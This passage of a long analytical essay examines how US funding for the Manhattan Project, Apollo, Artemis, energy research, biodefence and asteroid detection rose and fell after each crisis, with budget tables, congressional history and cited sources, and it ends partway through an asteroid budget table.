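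The other reading is that the budget lasted because the Soviet Union replaced Germany and Japan as the rival. Groves was already offering a postwar reason in April 1945, when he argued in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the United States would be much safer if it continued to lead in atomic weapons. Buck (1983), in the Energy Department pamphlet *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, writes that David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, had hoped to develop peaceful uses of the atom, but the emerging Cold War soon forced him to devote most of his resources to weapons.

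The timing complicates this reading, because spending doubled between fiscal 1947 and fiscal 1949, and fiscal 1949 ended two months before the first Soviet atomic test on 29 August 1949. About four fifths of the added money went on construction and the workers' towns, partly to replace what the Army had put up in a hurry. The Commission began building the first of two new reactors at the plutonium works in September 1947. According to Buck, the stock of nuclear components for bombs rose from 13 in fiscal 1947 to 50 a year later. Distrust of the Soviet Union was growing in these years, but no single shock started the recovery.

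The test had little immediate effect on spending. The total rose by only 6% in fiscal 1950, because payments lag behind decisions. But the test did start an argument over whether to build a hydrogen bomb. The Commission's scientific advisers opposed an all-out effort. The physicist Edward Teller, some of the commissioners and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the programme, supported one. On 31 January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

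North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. In October the Atomic Energy Commission began an expansion that cost $3 billion over three years and added plants at the wartime sites and in Ohio, Kentucky and South Carolina. The Commission's *Ninth Semiannual Report to the Congress*, on the year 1950, records that its existing plants were already running at full capacity. Annual spending rose by $1.1 billion between fiscal 1950 and fiscal 1952, and plant construction made up three quarters of the increase. Buck attributes the expansion to the hydrogen bomb and the war together, and yearly totals cannot separate their effects. The war seems to have affected the timing more, since the big increases came after it began.

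In fiscal 1952 the programme spent an average of $147 million a month. Consumer prices had risen by about half since 1944, so this was roughly equal to the wartime peak in real terms. Contractors employed 135,967 people that December, up from 51,833 three years earlier and more than the whole Manhattan Project employed at its height.

The Atomic Energy Commission's spending stayed far above its late-1940s level after the Korean armistice of 1953, as the ratchet theory would predict. On the Commission's tenth anniversary, Time magazine reported that it was spending $2 billion a year, about as much as the original bomb had cost in total. Buck's accounts show spending of between $2.3 billion and $2.5 billion in every fiscal year from 1966 to 1974, though after inflation it fell by about a third over the period. By then the Commission also had a large civilian reactor programme, so not all of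 this money paid for bombs.

Decades of rivalry with a country whose weapons tests Americans could detect explain this better than urgency does. But the spending that the rivalry prompted also employed people who would defend the budget. The Savannah River plant in South Carolina, where the Commission had begun work only in 1950, had 39,481 contractor workers in December 1952. The Joint Committee, which specialised in atomic energy, had supported expansion before the Korean War began. The Manhattan Project had no such committee behind it in 1945, which may be one reason its budget fell so far before anyone rebuilt it.

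### What secrecy removed

Secrecy spared the project open debate and a recorded vote on its purpose, but it also kept the project from winning public support of its own, so it relied on support for the war. The Congressional Research Service points out that the president and Congress could count on public backing for the war effort, of which the bomb was a part. This was easy because the project took only a small share of US war spending, which Wellerstein estimates at a little under 1%. A peacetime programme of the same size would have no larger popular cause to rely on.

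Wartime habits also helped keep the project secret. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, noticed a congressman who knew about it talking to a reporter. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter did not. Edmondson notes that the government censored the press far more heavily during the war than anyone would expect now. Members of Congress she spoke to doubted that such a secret would hold today, though she thinks senior members of the security committees usually keep what they hear to themselves.

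Secrecy also did harm, some of it to the budget, and it did not keep out Soviet spies. Fewer than a dozen people took part in decisions about wartime atomic policy. Stimson did not appoint a committee on postwar questions until May 1945, and Congress rejected the bill the committee favoured because it left too much to the military. The United States therefore ended the war without an agreed atomic policy, and Wellerstein blames this for at least part of the decline that followed. Few people outside the project knew it existed, so few could have prepared a follow-on programme. Most of the workers did not know what they were making, so they had no reason to defend the project's purpose after the war.

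The years after 1946 are therefore a better guide to peacetime budgets than the war years. By November 1945 Groves was giving printed testimony to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), and from 1947 the Commission had to ask Congress for its money like other agencies, although much of its work remained secret. Hidden funding also survived: Tim Weiner, a reporter who investigated the Pentagon's secret spending, traces today's "black budget" for intelligence and weapons to the 1944 "expediting production" item. Only programmes whose purpose is itself a state secret can be funded this way. Wellerstein would want another Manhattan Project only if we faced a danger comparable to the feared Nazi bomb, and he warns that even then it would not be a model of orderly or democratic government science.

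## Why Apollo's money fell before the first landing

Apollo was funded openly, unlike the Manhattan Project. In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for the money and said it would be a heavy expense for years. Congress agreed, and then voted on NASA's budget in public every year. Even so, NASA's appropriations for the decade peaked in fiscal 1965, more than three years before the first Apollo crew flew.

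### The budget from 1960 to 1973

Casey Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* uses NASA's budget documents to Congress to work out how much the agency committed to Apollo each year. The table sets his figures beside the requests and appropriations for the whole agency, which end in 1971 and come from *After Apollo, What Next?*, a chapter in NASA's official history of its Houston centre. The last column spreads Apollo's total over 14 years along the beta curve, the cost analysts' standard formula, set to put half of the money in the first half of the schedule. All sums are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation, and fiscal years then ran from July to June.

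| Fiscal year | NASA: request to Congress | NASA: appropriation | Apollo: obligations | Apollo: beta curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 1961 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 1962 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 0.88 | 1.19 |
| 1963 | 3.79 | 3.67 | 2.00 | 1.94 |
| 1964 | 5.71 | 5.10 | 3.17 | 2.62 |
| 1965 | 5.45 | 5.25 | 3.20 | 3.13 |
| 1966 | 5.26 | 5.18 | 3.33 | 3.41 |
| 1967 | 5.01 | 4.97 | 3.38 | 3.41 |
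| 1968 | 5.10 | 4.59 | 3.01 | 3.13 |
| 1969 | 4.37 | 4.00 | 2.45 | 2.62 |
| 1970 | 3.72 | 3.70 | 1.93 | 1.94 |
| 1971 | 3.33 | 3.27 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 1972 | – | – | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| 1973 | – | – | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Writers date the peak differently because they measure different things. NASA's appropriation peaked in fiscal 1965. Apollo's obligations kept rising for two more years, since most of the early cuts hit other programmes and Congress gave NASA no-year money that it could carry forward. The Planetary Society dates the peak of Apollo spending to 1966. Obligations rose only 1.2% between 1966 and 1967, less than inflation, so in constant dollars they were higher in 1966.

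The two common totals for Apollo's cost, $19.4 billion and $25.8 billion, differ mainly in what they include. The lower one comes from data first published in the 1970s, now on NASA's history website as a table of Apollo "appropriations". Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, found that the table mixes sums NASA had requested with sums it had committed, and lists nothing for the Saturn I rocket before fiscal 1964, although the rocket first flew in 1961. The table also omits $5.2 billion of facilities and overhead. Dreier's total of $25.8 billion is within 1.6% of the $25.4 billion NASA reported to Congress in 1973, and he suspects that NASA left out some early work on the Saturn rockets. He would also count the Gemini flights and the robotic probes that prepared the way, which brings the whole lunar effort to $28 billion.

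### How much of the fall was normal

Spending on different parts of Apollo peaked at different times. Spending on launch sites and other facilities reached $638 million in fiscal 1964 and had nearly stopped two years later. Spending on the Saturn rockets peaked in 1966, on the spacecraft in 1967, and on operations and support in 1968. By the end of June 1969, three weeks before the first landing, NASA had committed 84% of the money Apollo would receive.

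Apollo's total is also close to the beta curve, with obligations never more than $170 million away from it from fiscal 1966 to fiscal 1971. The fall in Apollo's own spending before the landing therefore needs no political explanation. The fit looks a little better than it should, because the total and the end date already reflect three missions that NASA cancelled in 1970, and because the Houston centre developed the formula in the 1960s, when Apollo was its main business.

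NASA's total budget is a better place to look for the effects of politics. Between fiscal 1965 and fiscal 1971, the agency's appropriation fell by $1.98 billion and Apollo's obligations by $2.09 billion. Comparing appropriations with obligations is rough, but it suggests that funding for the rest of the agency stayed about flat in dollars and fell after inflation, so no growth elsewhere replaced Apollo. Thomas Miller, a financial analyst at the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, estimated that NASA would need at least $5.5 billion in fiscal 1968 to sustain its flight programmes, and $7 billion by 1976. Congress gave it $4.59 billion for 1968. By Miller's estimate, then, NASA was already short of money that year, though he assumed that the country wanted to keep flying at that rate, which was the point in dispute.

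### The revolt of 1963

The first serious resistance came in November 1962, after NASA's appropriation had roughly doubled two years in a row. Brainerd Holmes, who ran the crewed flight programme, wanted another $400 million to cover unexpected costs. James Webb, NASA's administrator, refused to ask Congress for it. According to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, an online edition of a NASA history, Webb also refused to take the money from NASA's scientific and other work, and told Kennedy that he would not be responsible for a programme that put the lunar landing above everything else. Kennedy agreed that the extra money could wait for the next regular budget.

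That budget, for fiscal 1964, asked for $5.7 billion, 54% more than the year before. Estimates of Apollo's final cost now ran as high as $40 billion. *Time* quoted former President Dwight Eisenhower calling anyone who would spend that much on a race for national prestige "nuts". Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, argued that uncrewed probes could gather better data for about 1% of the cost. Warren Weaver of the Sloan Foundation listed what $30 billion could buy instead, including a 10% raise for every American teacher for ten years. Ten scientists testified before the Senate space committee. They tended to agree that the deadline encouraged waste, but they did not agree that Apollo was distorting American science.

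The House space committee cut $474 million from the request, and Congress as a whole eventually cut $612 million. According to Time, committee members still wanted the United States to lead in space but had lost confidence in Webb's management. Holmes had just resigned, and members complained that NASA could not say firmly how it would spend the money.

Congress was objecting to how fast NASA's budget was growing. The House passed NASA's authorization by six votes to one, and the final appropriation was still 39% larger than the previous year's. But the cut hurt the schedule, or at least NASA's confidence in it. Before the cut, Webb had said he was confident of a landing within the decade. In spring 1964, according to Apollo Explorer, he told Congress only that it was possible if everything went well.

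### Cuts to the follow-on, 1966 to 1968

NASA had been studying space stations since 1959, and in 1965 it set up an office for what it came to call Apollo Applications. This follow-on programme was meant to use Apollo's rockets and spacecraft for longer stays on the Moon and for laboratories in Earth orbit. It started small, with $51 million in fiscal 1966 and $80 million in fiscal 1967.

NASA wanted $5.58 billion for fiscal 1967. President Lyndon Johnson reduced that to $5.012 billion before he sent the budget to Congress, which cut only another $44 million, so the president made more than nine tenths of the total cut. The Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that reviewed agencies' requests, cut Apollo Applications but left Apollo almost untouched, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, another of the NASA histories.

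Johnson complained to Webb that NASA could have spent less in 1965 but had not. He said that he had problems and "you fellows are not cooperating with me". In the Senate, William Proxmire proposed cutting NASA's budget by $500 million and then by $150 million. Both proposals failed, the second by a smaller margin. Even Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on crewed spaceflight and was one of NASA's strongest supporters in Congress, warned in August 1966 that space was no longer the priority it had been. He blamed NASA for failing to plan ahead.

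Johnson's budget director, Charles Schultze, wanted to go further. Early in 1966 he proposed that the president put off the landing until the 1970s and cancel the work planned to follow it, but Johnson refused. Schultze tried again in 1967, arguing that NASA would probably miss the date anyway and that it would be better to give it up for a good reason than because of a technical failure. Johnson kept the date and reluctantly accepted some cuts. In a 1999 interview reprinted in The Space Review's *Astronauts, guns, and butter*, Schultze played down his proposals, saying he had only wanted to slow the programme by a couple of hundred million dollars a year.

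The largest cut since 1963 came in the fiscal 1968 budget. NASA requested $5.1 billion, and Congress removed $517 million, according to Apollo Explorer, or $511 million in the Houston history's table. Johnson said in August 1967 that he would not oppose it, since the federal deficit might reach $29 billion, more than three times the forecast. Congress divided the cut very unevenly:

| Fiscal 1968 | Request | Cut by Congress | Share cut |
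|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | $2,546.5 million | $50.5 million | 2% |
| Space science | $674.6 million | $146.6 million | 22% |
| Apollo Applications | $454.7 million | $139.2 million | 31% |
| Advanced mission studies | $8.0 million | $8.0 million | 100% |

The cuts to space science included all of Voyager, a plan to send robots to Mars (NASA later reused the name for other probes). Apollo Applications lost more money after the vote because NASA had to cover shortages elsewhere, and it ended the year with $253 million. In 1968 Congress passed an emergency law to hold down federal spending. For fiscal 1969 NASA requested $440 million for Apollo Applications and got about $136 million in new money, while Apollo received all but $14 million of the $2.04 billion requested for it. Over the two years, Apollo lost 1.4% of the money requested for it, and Apollo Applications lost more than half.

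### Nixon's choices

Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, six months before the first landing. He appointed a Space Task Group, which included Vice President Spiro Agnew and the head of NASA, to recommend what should come next. That September, two months after Apollo 11, the group offered three plans, all leading to a crewed landing on Mars before the end of the century. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, puts the cost of the most ambitious plan at $8 billion a year by 1976 and of the least ambitious at a little over $4 billion a year through the 1970s. For fiscal 1971 Nixon asked Congress for $3.3 billion, well below the cheapest plan.

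Congress cut NASA's requests by only 0.5% for fiscal 1970 and 1.9% for fiscal 1971, yet the appropriation fell by 18% over those two years because the requests themselves had shrunk. According to a study by Arnold Levine, cited in the Houston history, officials at the Bureau of the Budget assumed after 1967 that the president would no longer restore anything they cut, so they trimmed NASA's requests before Congress saw them and left the agency to choose among its own programmes.

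After the first landing, Apollo also lost its protection from budget cuts. In July 1969, NASA planned nine more flights, Apollo 12 to Apollo 20. It dropped Apollo 20 early in 1970 because the fiscal 1971 budget had no room for it, and cancelled two more flights that September after another cut took $50 million from Apollo. Apollo's obligations fell by 42% in fiscal 1971. *Moonport* treats much of that fall as an expected slowdown, which the beta curve supports, but that does not explain the three cancelled flights, since NASA had planned to fly them.

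Apollo 17 left the Moon in December 1972. In its next budget proposal, NASA wrote that "FY 1974 funding is not required." Apollo's obligations in fiscal 1973 were only $180 million. The remaining hardware flew under other budget lines. In 1973 a Saturn V launched Skylab, a small space station and the remnant of Apollo Applications, and in 1975 the last Apollo spacecraft met a Soviet one in orbit.

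### Why no successor got the money

Competition for money explains the timing best. Schultze put the extra cost of the Vietnam War at $20 billion to $25 billion a year by about 1969, three or four times the space budget. Johnson also wanted to protect the Great Society, his new programmes for health care, education and the poor. When he asked for a tax increase in 1967, Congress demanded spending cuts in return, and the two sides agreed on cuts of about $2.5 billion. Schultze recalled proposing to take about $350 million of that from space, slightly more than its proportional share.

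Pressure on the federal budget is a weaker explanation of why the money never came back. Federal spending almost doubled during the 1960s, so the government was funding higher priorities while it cut NASA. Paul Purser, an aide to the director of NASA's Houston centre, thought that money for a successor to Apollo would arrive only after a successful landing or a sudden drop in military spending. The landing succeeded, but the next budget request was lower. NASA's budget levelled off in the 1970s, far below its peak.

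The lead over the Soviet Union had changed what politicians thought they were paying for. *Chariots for Apollo* holds that by 1966 the successes of Gemini and the early Saturn rockets had persuaded many Americans that they had won the race. *Moonport* calls détente, the easing of relations between the two countries, probably the biggest reason for Apollo's decline. Détente came too late to explain the cuts of 1966 to 1968, but it fits Nixon's years better, when the two governments agreed on the joint flight of 1975. A comfortable lead could explain the earlier cuts, but historians infer that Congress believed in that lead from the way it behaved, and it would have behaved much the same if it had simply been short of money.

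Apollo's definite goal explains which programmes lost funding. Everyone could tell whether NASA had landed a crew on the Moon by the end of 1969, so a cut that made it miss the date would have been a visible failure. Apollo Applications had no comparable goal to miss. The Houston history compares Apollo to American political parties that campaigned for one thing, such as prohibition, and rarely outlived their success.

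NASA also never gave Congress a clear second goal. Teague's staff asked the agency to name specific missions, with costs and benefits, by December 1966. At a conference that October, a moderator asked Edward Welsh, who ran the White House space council, what the administration wanted to do after Apollo. Welsh answered that there would be goals and that the key was the proper mix of them. Robert Gilruth, the director of the Houston centre, warned headquarters that the plans for Apollo Applications used spacecraft for jobs they were not designed for, and that the constant revisions were taking managers away from the landing. He wanted a permanent space station instead. Even if NASA had made a firm proposal, Congress might still have put the war first.

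Public support was thin the whole time. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, found that between 45% and 60% of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space throughout the 1960s. Only one poll, from the month of the first landing, found a majority (53%) who thought Apollo was worth the cost. In the summer of 1965, a third of the public wanted to cut the space budget and 16% wanted to raise it. Three and a half years later, 40% wanted to cut it and 14% wanted to raise it.

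Launius warns that answers about funding depend heavily on how pollsters word the question. He also reports that about 80% of the public has favoured the status quo in space funding since 1965, which is hard to reconcile with a third who wanted cuts. Even if the polls are right, they can't explain when the money fell, because public support was already weak in 1965, when NASA had its largest appropriation. Weak support probably made it easier for politicians to cut the budget. In a later study, Launius concluded that public support had mattered less to NASA than most people claim and that a small base of supporters had sustained its programmes (abstract reproduced in part in Cowing 2018, *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal*).

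### What kept the landing funded

Most voters thought Apollo was too expensive, but it still got nearly all the money NASA requested until it reached its goal. Much of the reason was the deadline Kennedy had set. Schultze said that getting to the Moon was "in concrete", and that getting there within the decade was "at least in soft concrete". Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, which people often say made his promise sacred, may have made the date harder to move, since nobody else could revise a dead president's pledge. But the House had already voted six to one for NASA that August, before he died. When an interviewer asked Schultze whether Kennedy's memory hung over the decisions, he said he was not sure.

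Webb prepared Congress for Apollo's cost from the beginning. According to *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, a web page that draws on Piers Bizony's biography of him, his staff first estimated $10 billion, then raised the figure to $13 billion after he told them to allow for things going wrong. Webb then told Congress that Apollo would cost upwards of $20 billion. If the story is accurate, his higher estimate saved NASA a great deal of trouble, because the final cost of $25.4 billion was about a quarter more than he had told Congress but nearly double his staff's $13 billion.

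He also spread the work widely. Time reported in 1963 that critics thought he distributed money for political reasons, citing the $123 million centre near Houston, in Vice President Johnson's home state, and a $50 million electronics centre planned for Boston, which would help Senator Edward Kennedy keep a campaign promise. The strategy won over potential opponents. Schultze did not recall much pressure from liberals in Congress to cut Apollo in favour of the poor, because "a lot of the liberals were in states that had funding."

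These defenders could not save everything, and the later cuts led NASA to close its Boston centre. In January 1967 Teague expected the number of people working on the space programme to fall from 400,000 to 200,000 within the year, and no one in Congress stopped the decline. As policy feedback theory would suggest, contractors and their districts had a stake in the landing, which they were already working on, and much less in a programme that was still mostly at the planning stage. Aleck Bond, a senior NASA engineer at Houston, remembered that staff there sensed no cutbacks until at least 1970, because the early layoffs hit only contractors' employees.

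### Seats on a subcommittee as a measure of support

Economists have tried to measure NASA's political value to Congress using congressional dominance theory, which holds that legislators control agencies through their committees and reward the agencies that are politically useful to them. They used the retention rate of Teague's subcommittee as a proxy for this value, reasoning that members keep seats that are worth having. They found that the size of NASA's appropriation accurately measured this value, but the gap between NASA's request and its appropriation did not. They concluded that the theory explains the general pattern of the Space Race years, although one of its propositions does not fit the history.

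The fiscal 1967 budget helps make sense of the finding about the gap. Johnson removed a tenth of what NASA wanted before sending his request to Congress, which then cut it by less than 1%. Judging support by congressional cuts alone misses the cuts made before Congress sees the request. The finding about appropriations is harder to interpret. It covers one agency and one subcommittee over a short period, and members also leave committees because they retire or lose elections. The causation could also run the other way, with members staying because the budget was large.

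### Artemis, a Moon programme on a flat budget

NASA began a second Moon programme, Artemis, after a 2017 presidential directive made the Moon the focus of US space exploration. In April 2026 the Artemis II mission took four astronauts around the Moon, the first crew to go there since 1972, and NASA plans a landing in 2028.

Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, calculates that NASA has spent an average of about $6 billion a year on Artemis since 2017, adjusted for inflation, and that Apollo peaked at about $42 billion a year in the same dollars. Artemis will have cost about $105 billion by its first landing, compared with about $290 billion for Apollo. The two are not strictly comparable, because NASA can now buy from a commercial space industry and use launch sites that Apollo paid for. Dreier criticizes Artemis's budget for staying the same each year for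 most of the program's life, regardless of engineering problems, whereas Apollo's early surge let NASA work on all its problems at once.

A flat budget may have made Artemis easier to keep. Its two main parts, the Orion crew capsule and the Space Launch System rocket, are older than the programme and have survived as presidents changed their destination between an asteroid, Mars and the Moon. By 2019 NASA had spent $16.6 billion on Orion over about 12 years, compared with $39 billion on the equivalent Apollo spacecraft by the same point in its development. Progress on Orion has been slow, but Apollo's budget had nearly disappeared 12 years after Kennedy's speech.

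As in the 1960s, members of Congress are justifying NASA's funding by rivalry with another country, now China, which aims to land astronauts on the Moon before 2030. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its spending bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, cites the need to win "the race against China to the Moon". At a hearing in April 2026, Hal Rogers, who chairs the House subcommittee that writes NASA's budget, compared the situation to the Apollo era, according to Legis1. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House science committee, describes himself as a budget hawk, but in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at NASA FY27 Budget Hearing* he called it "simply not smart" to shortchange NASA while China was competing with it in every area of space.

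The Senate bill's goal for Artemis, a sustained American presence on the Moon, is vaguer than Apollo's and has no obvious end point. But the landing planned for 2028 is the part that voters will recognise. Whether American or Chinese astronauts get there first, politicians could then conclude that the race is over, as many did in 1966.

For now, Artemis is the safest part of NASA. The White House proposed to cut the agency by 24% for fiscal 2026, and Congress rejected nearly all of the cut. For fiscal 2027 the White House proposed a 23% cut that would spare only human exploration and remove close to half of the science budget. SpacePolicyOnline's *House Science Committee Opposes Cuts in NASA's FY2027 Budget Request* reported in April 2026 that members of both parties on the committee opposed it. In 1967 the roles were reversed, with Congress making the cuts and the president letting them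 pass, but crewed flight to the Moon was protected then too. The Senate committee's bill would give NASA $24.9 billion, including $8.3 billion for Artemis, well above the programme's average. In early October 2026 Congress had not finished the regular spending bills, so NASA was running on a stopgap law, and the White House wanted extra money for Artemis in the next stopgap.

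## Energy, pandemic and asteroid budgets after their shocks

Three American programmes are closer comparisons than the Manhattan Project or Apollo for spending on a danger that no single achievement removes: energy research after the 1973 oil embargo, preparation for epidemics and biological attacks after the 2001 anthrax letters, and NASA's search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each ended with an achievement that everyone could see. The oil shortage passed, but the threat of infectious disease remained, and the meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 did not change the odds of an asteroid strike.

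The energy budget fell, the disease budget held up in total while some of its parts shrank, and the asteroid budget grew about eightyfold between 2009 and 2024. If money followed danger, the energy budget should have fallen and the disease budget should have held steady, but the asteroid budget should not have changed.

### Energy research and the price of oil

Before the embargo, federal energy research was mostly nuclear research, run by the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress broke up the Commission in 1974 and gave its research to a new energy agency. In 1977 Congress merged that agency with about 50 other offices and programmes to form the Department of Energy. That April, President Jimmy Carter told Americans that energy was the greatest challenge they would face in their lifetimes, apart from preventing war. The Iranian Revolution then set off a second oil crisis, which lasted until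 1981.

The budget fell sharply after the peak years of 1975 to 1980, when spending averaged $7 billion. By the Congressional Research Service's totals, the other 29 years between 1974 and 2008 averaged about $2.7 billion, in 2008 dollars. According to Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation's needs?*, the energy technology budget fell 81% in 2020 dollars, from about $9.9 billion in 1978 to about $1.9 billion in 1998.

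The usual explanation is that oil became cheap again, but this accounts for only part of what happened to the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. Congress created the corporation in 1980 to support large projects that industry considered too risky. The plants would have made substitutes for oil and gas from sources such as coal, and they made commercial sense only while oil was expensive. Oil prices had fallen markedly by the time the corporation closed in 1986. The Congressional Research Service also lists environmental problems, administrative troubles and a lack of support from President Ronald Reagan's administration among the causes.

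The timing also suggests that the falling oil price was not the only cause. Research budgets shrank steadily through the 1980s, and the cuts began well before the price had finished falling. Reagan took office in January 1981, when some critics already thought the big demonstration projects were too elaborate and had too little to do with research or the market. The recession, the falling price and the new president all pushed the budget down, so nobody can say how far it would have fallen under a president who supported the programme.

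The programme's conflicting goals also made it harder to defend. A plant that turned coal into liquid fuel made supplies more diverse, but it could easily lose money and harm the environment. And while the government itself used the bomb and the Moon rocket, the energy programme depended on private companies to adopt its technologies, and cheap oil gave them little reason to.

The research budget did not rise again with oil prices after 2004, and in June 2009 the House rejected, by 256 votes to 172, an amendment for a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence". The next big increase came from the response to the financial crisis. The 2009 economic stimulus law provided more than $80 billion for clean energy, according to Rhodium Group's *Quantifying Federal Investments in Advancing Energy Innovation*. Even so, the Energy Department's spending on research, development and demonstration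 was 0.07% of GDP in 2023, half its share in 1979.

In absolute terms, the budget has recovered part of the loss. Climate Policy Lab's *Climate Policy Databases* gives $5.8 billion for 2025 in 2020 dollars, about three times the 1998 figure and three fifths of the 1978 figure, if the two sources count the same programmes. The White House then proposed $2.9 billion for 2026, which would return spending to its mid-1980s level.

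By another official count, in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal budget authority for Energy (270) R&D and R&D plant*, the proposed cut was 67%, partly because fossil fuel research is entered at minus $399 million. The entry is negative presumably because the White House wanted to cancel money Congress had already granted.

### Preparing for anthrax, Ebola and COVID-19

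In the autumn of 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. Preparations for such an attack had already begun. According to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID-19*, President Bill Clinton reportedly read a novel about bioterrorism in 1998 and pushed for a stockpile of medicines. In 1999 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began paying universities to train health workers for such emergencies. The attacks thus opened a policy window when specialists had proposals ready, much as Kingdon's theory describes. Congress passed the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 almost unanimously.

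The money came just as quickly. According to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories in three countries, President George W. Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism appropriation in January 2002. Of this, $1.1 billion went to improving preparedness, disease surveillance and hospitals' capacity to take in a sudden wave of patients. Many of the roughly 2,000 US public health laboratories bought equipment and hired staff in what the history calls a "brief surge" of spending.

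The total budget did not go back down. Thirteen years after the attacks, the federal biodefence budget was nearly 11 times what it had been when the letters arrived, according to *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors*. In *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, Sell and Watson (2013) added up funding for civilian programmes across nine departments and agencies. They separated programmes that deal only with deliberate biological threats from those that also serve other purposes, such as basic research on infectious disease. The table leaves out Project BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs, which received its money in a few large instalments. Sums are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

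| Fiscal year | Programmes with other uses too | Programmes for biodefence only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 5,169 | 671 | 5,840 |
| 2007 | 4,840 | 646 | 5,486 |
| 2008 | 4,841 | 615 | 5,455 |
| 2009 | 5,392 | 608 | 6,001 |
| 2010 | 5,219 | 435 | 5,654 |
| 2011 | 5,176 | 558 | 5,734 |
| 2012 | 5,081 | 478 | 5,560 |
| 2013 (estimate) | 5,340 | 517 | 5,857 |
| 2014 (request) | 5,858 | 585 | 6,443 |

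Total biodefence funding was almost the same in 2013 as in 2006, a fall of roughly an eighth after inflation. Before inflation, funding for programmes that also had other uses rose 3% over those years, while funding for programmes solely for biodefence fell 23%. The actual gap may be smaller, because agencies had merged some biodefence programmes into broader budget lines, which Sell and Watson say makes funding look higher than it was. Most of the increase requested for 2014 was to build one new animal disease laboratory.

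Funding also fell for the local services that would have to respond to an outbreak, even though the total held steady. The 2014 request for the CDC's grants to state and local health departments was 30% below what they had received in 2002. The request for the Hospital Preparedness Program, the only federal source of money for preparing the healthcare system for emergencies, was 46% below its 2006 level. Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli (2020), in *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States*, found that the programme's budget shrank consistently from 2003 to 2018.

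These cuts could reflect fading attention, general budget limits or both. Fading attention is the usual explanation, and the laboratories' brief surge fits Downs's cycle well. But Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, describe 16 years of support from both parties, under both Bush and Barack Obama. Congress also capped discretionary spending in 2011 and let across-the-board cuts take effect in 2013, which would have squeezed these grants even if legislators had stayed focused on anthrax. None of these studies measured attention separately from funding.

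New outbreaks brought new funding, most of it for the emergency itself. In November 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Obama asked for about $6.2 billion, and Congress granted about $5.4 billion the next month. Less than three years later, President Donald Trump's budget proposed cutting health security programmes, a broader group than Sell and Watson's, by $1.25 billion, or 9%. It was the largest cut proposed in more than a decade, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *President's proposed FY2018 budget includes largest cut to health security programs* (2017).

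The following year's request was for $13.6 billion, a cut of $636 million, as the center reported in *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018). This second cut started from about $14.2 billion, no lower than the starting point for the first, so Congress had probably refused most of the first cut.

COVID-19 did far more damage than the anthrax letters or the Ebola cases that reached the United States, but officials still did not get the long-term money they wanted. In 2022 President Joe Biden's administration asked for about $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress did not provide it. The health department's emergency arm, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), estimated that vaccines, drugs and other medical defences would need $64.0 billion through fiscal 2026, not counting emergency COVID-19 money.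 The trade magazine Leader's Edge (2025) reported that the second Trump administration began cutting or eliminating many biodefence programmes in early 2025.

CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* describes the next attempt, in July 2026. The agencies estimated that they needed $53.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to 2029, compared with $20 billion if funding stayed flat. Most of the difference would go to BARDA, which pays companies to develop vaccines and treatments. It would get $33.2 billion instead of $5.3 billion. Annual funding for the Strategic National Stockpile of drugs and supplies would rise from $750 million to more than $2 billion. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations said that the budget lacked a cohesive plan and that competing agencies kept the government from setting clear priorities. A hantavirus outbreak and an Ebola outbreak in Africa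 had already prompted criticism of the earlier cuts.

BARDA's budget is still much larger than it was before COVID-19. Its 2026 budget is about $1.8 billion, which probably includes BioShield money. The 2014 request was $415 million, or $665 million with BioShield. Policy feedback theory would predict this growth to last, because BARDA pays companies that would notice at once if their contracts stopped. The theory explains the state and local grants less well, since they shrank even though every state has a health department with staff to lose. A possible reason is that voters rarely see what the departments prevent.

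### The asteroid search before and after Chelyabinsk

On 15 February 2013 a rock 18 metres across exploded above Chelyabinsk with the force of 30 atomic bombs. It blew out windows and injured more than 1,000 people, but nobody is known to have died. It was a nearly ideal example of the kind of warning that some people hope will bring money for a neglected danger.

Congress had already ordered NASA in a 2005 law to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but the law provided no money for the search. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, found that for five years the agency spent less than $4 million a year on it, less than its headquarters staff spent on travel. The table gives his figures for the following decade in millions of dollars, with the main development behind each change in the last column.

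| Fiscal year | White House request | Received | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | Plan to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | |
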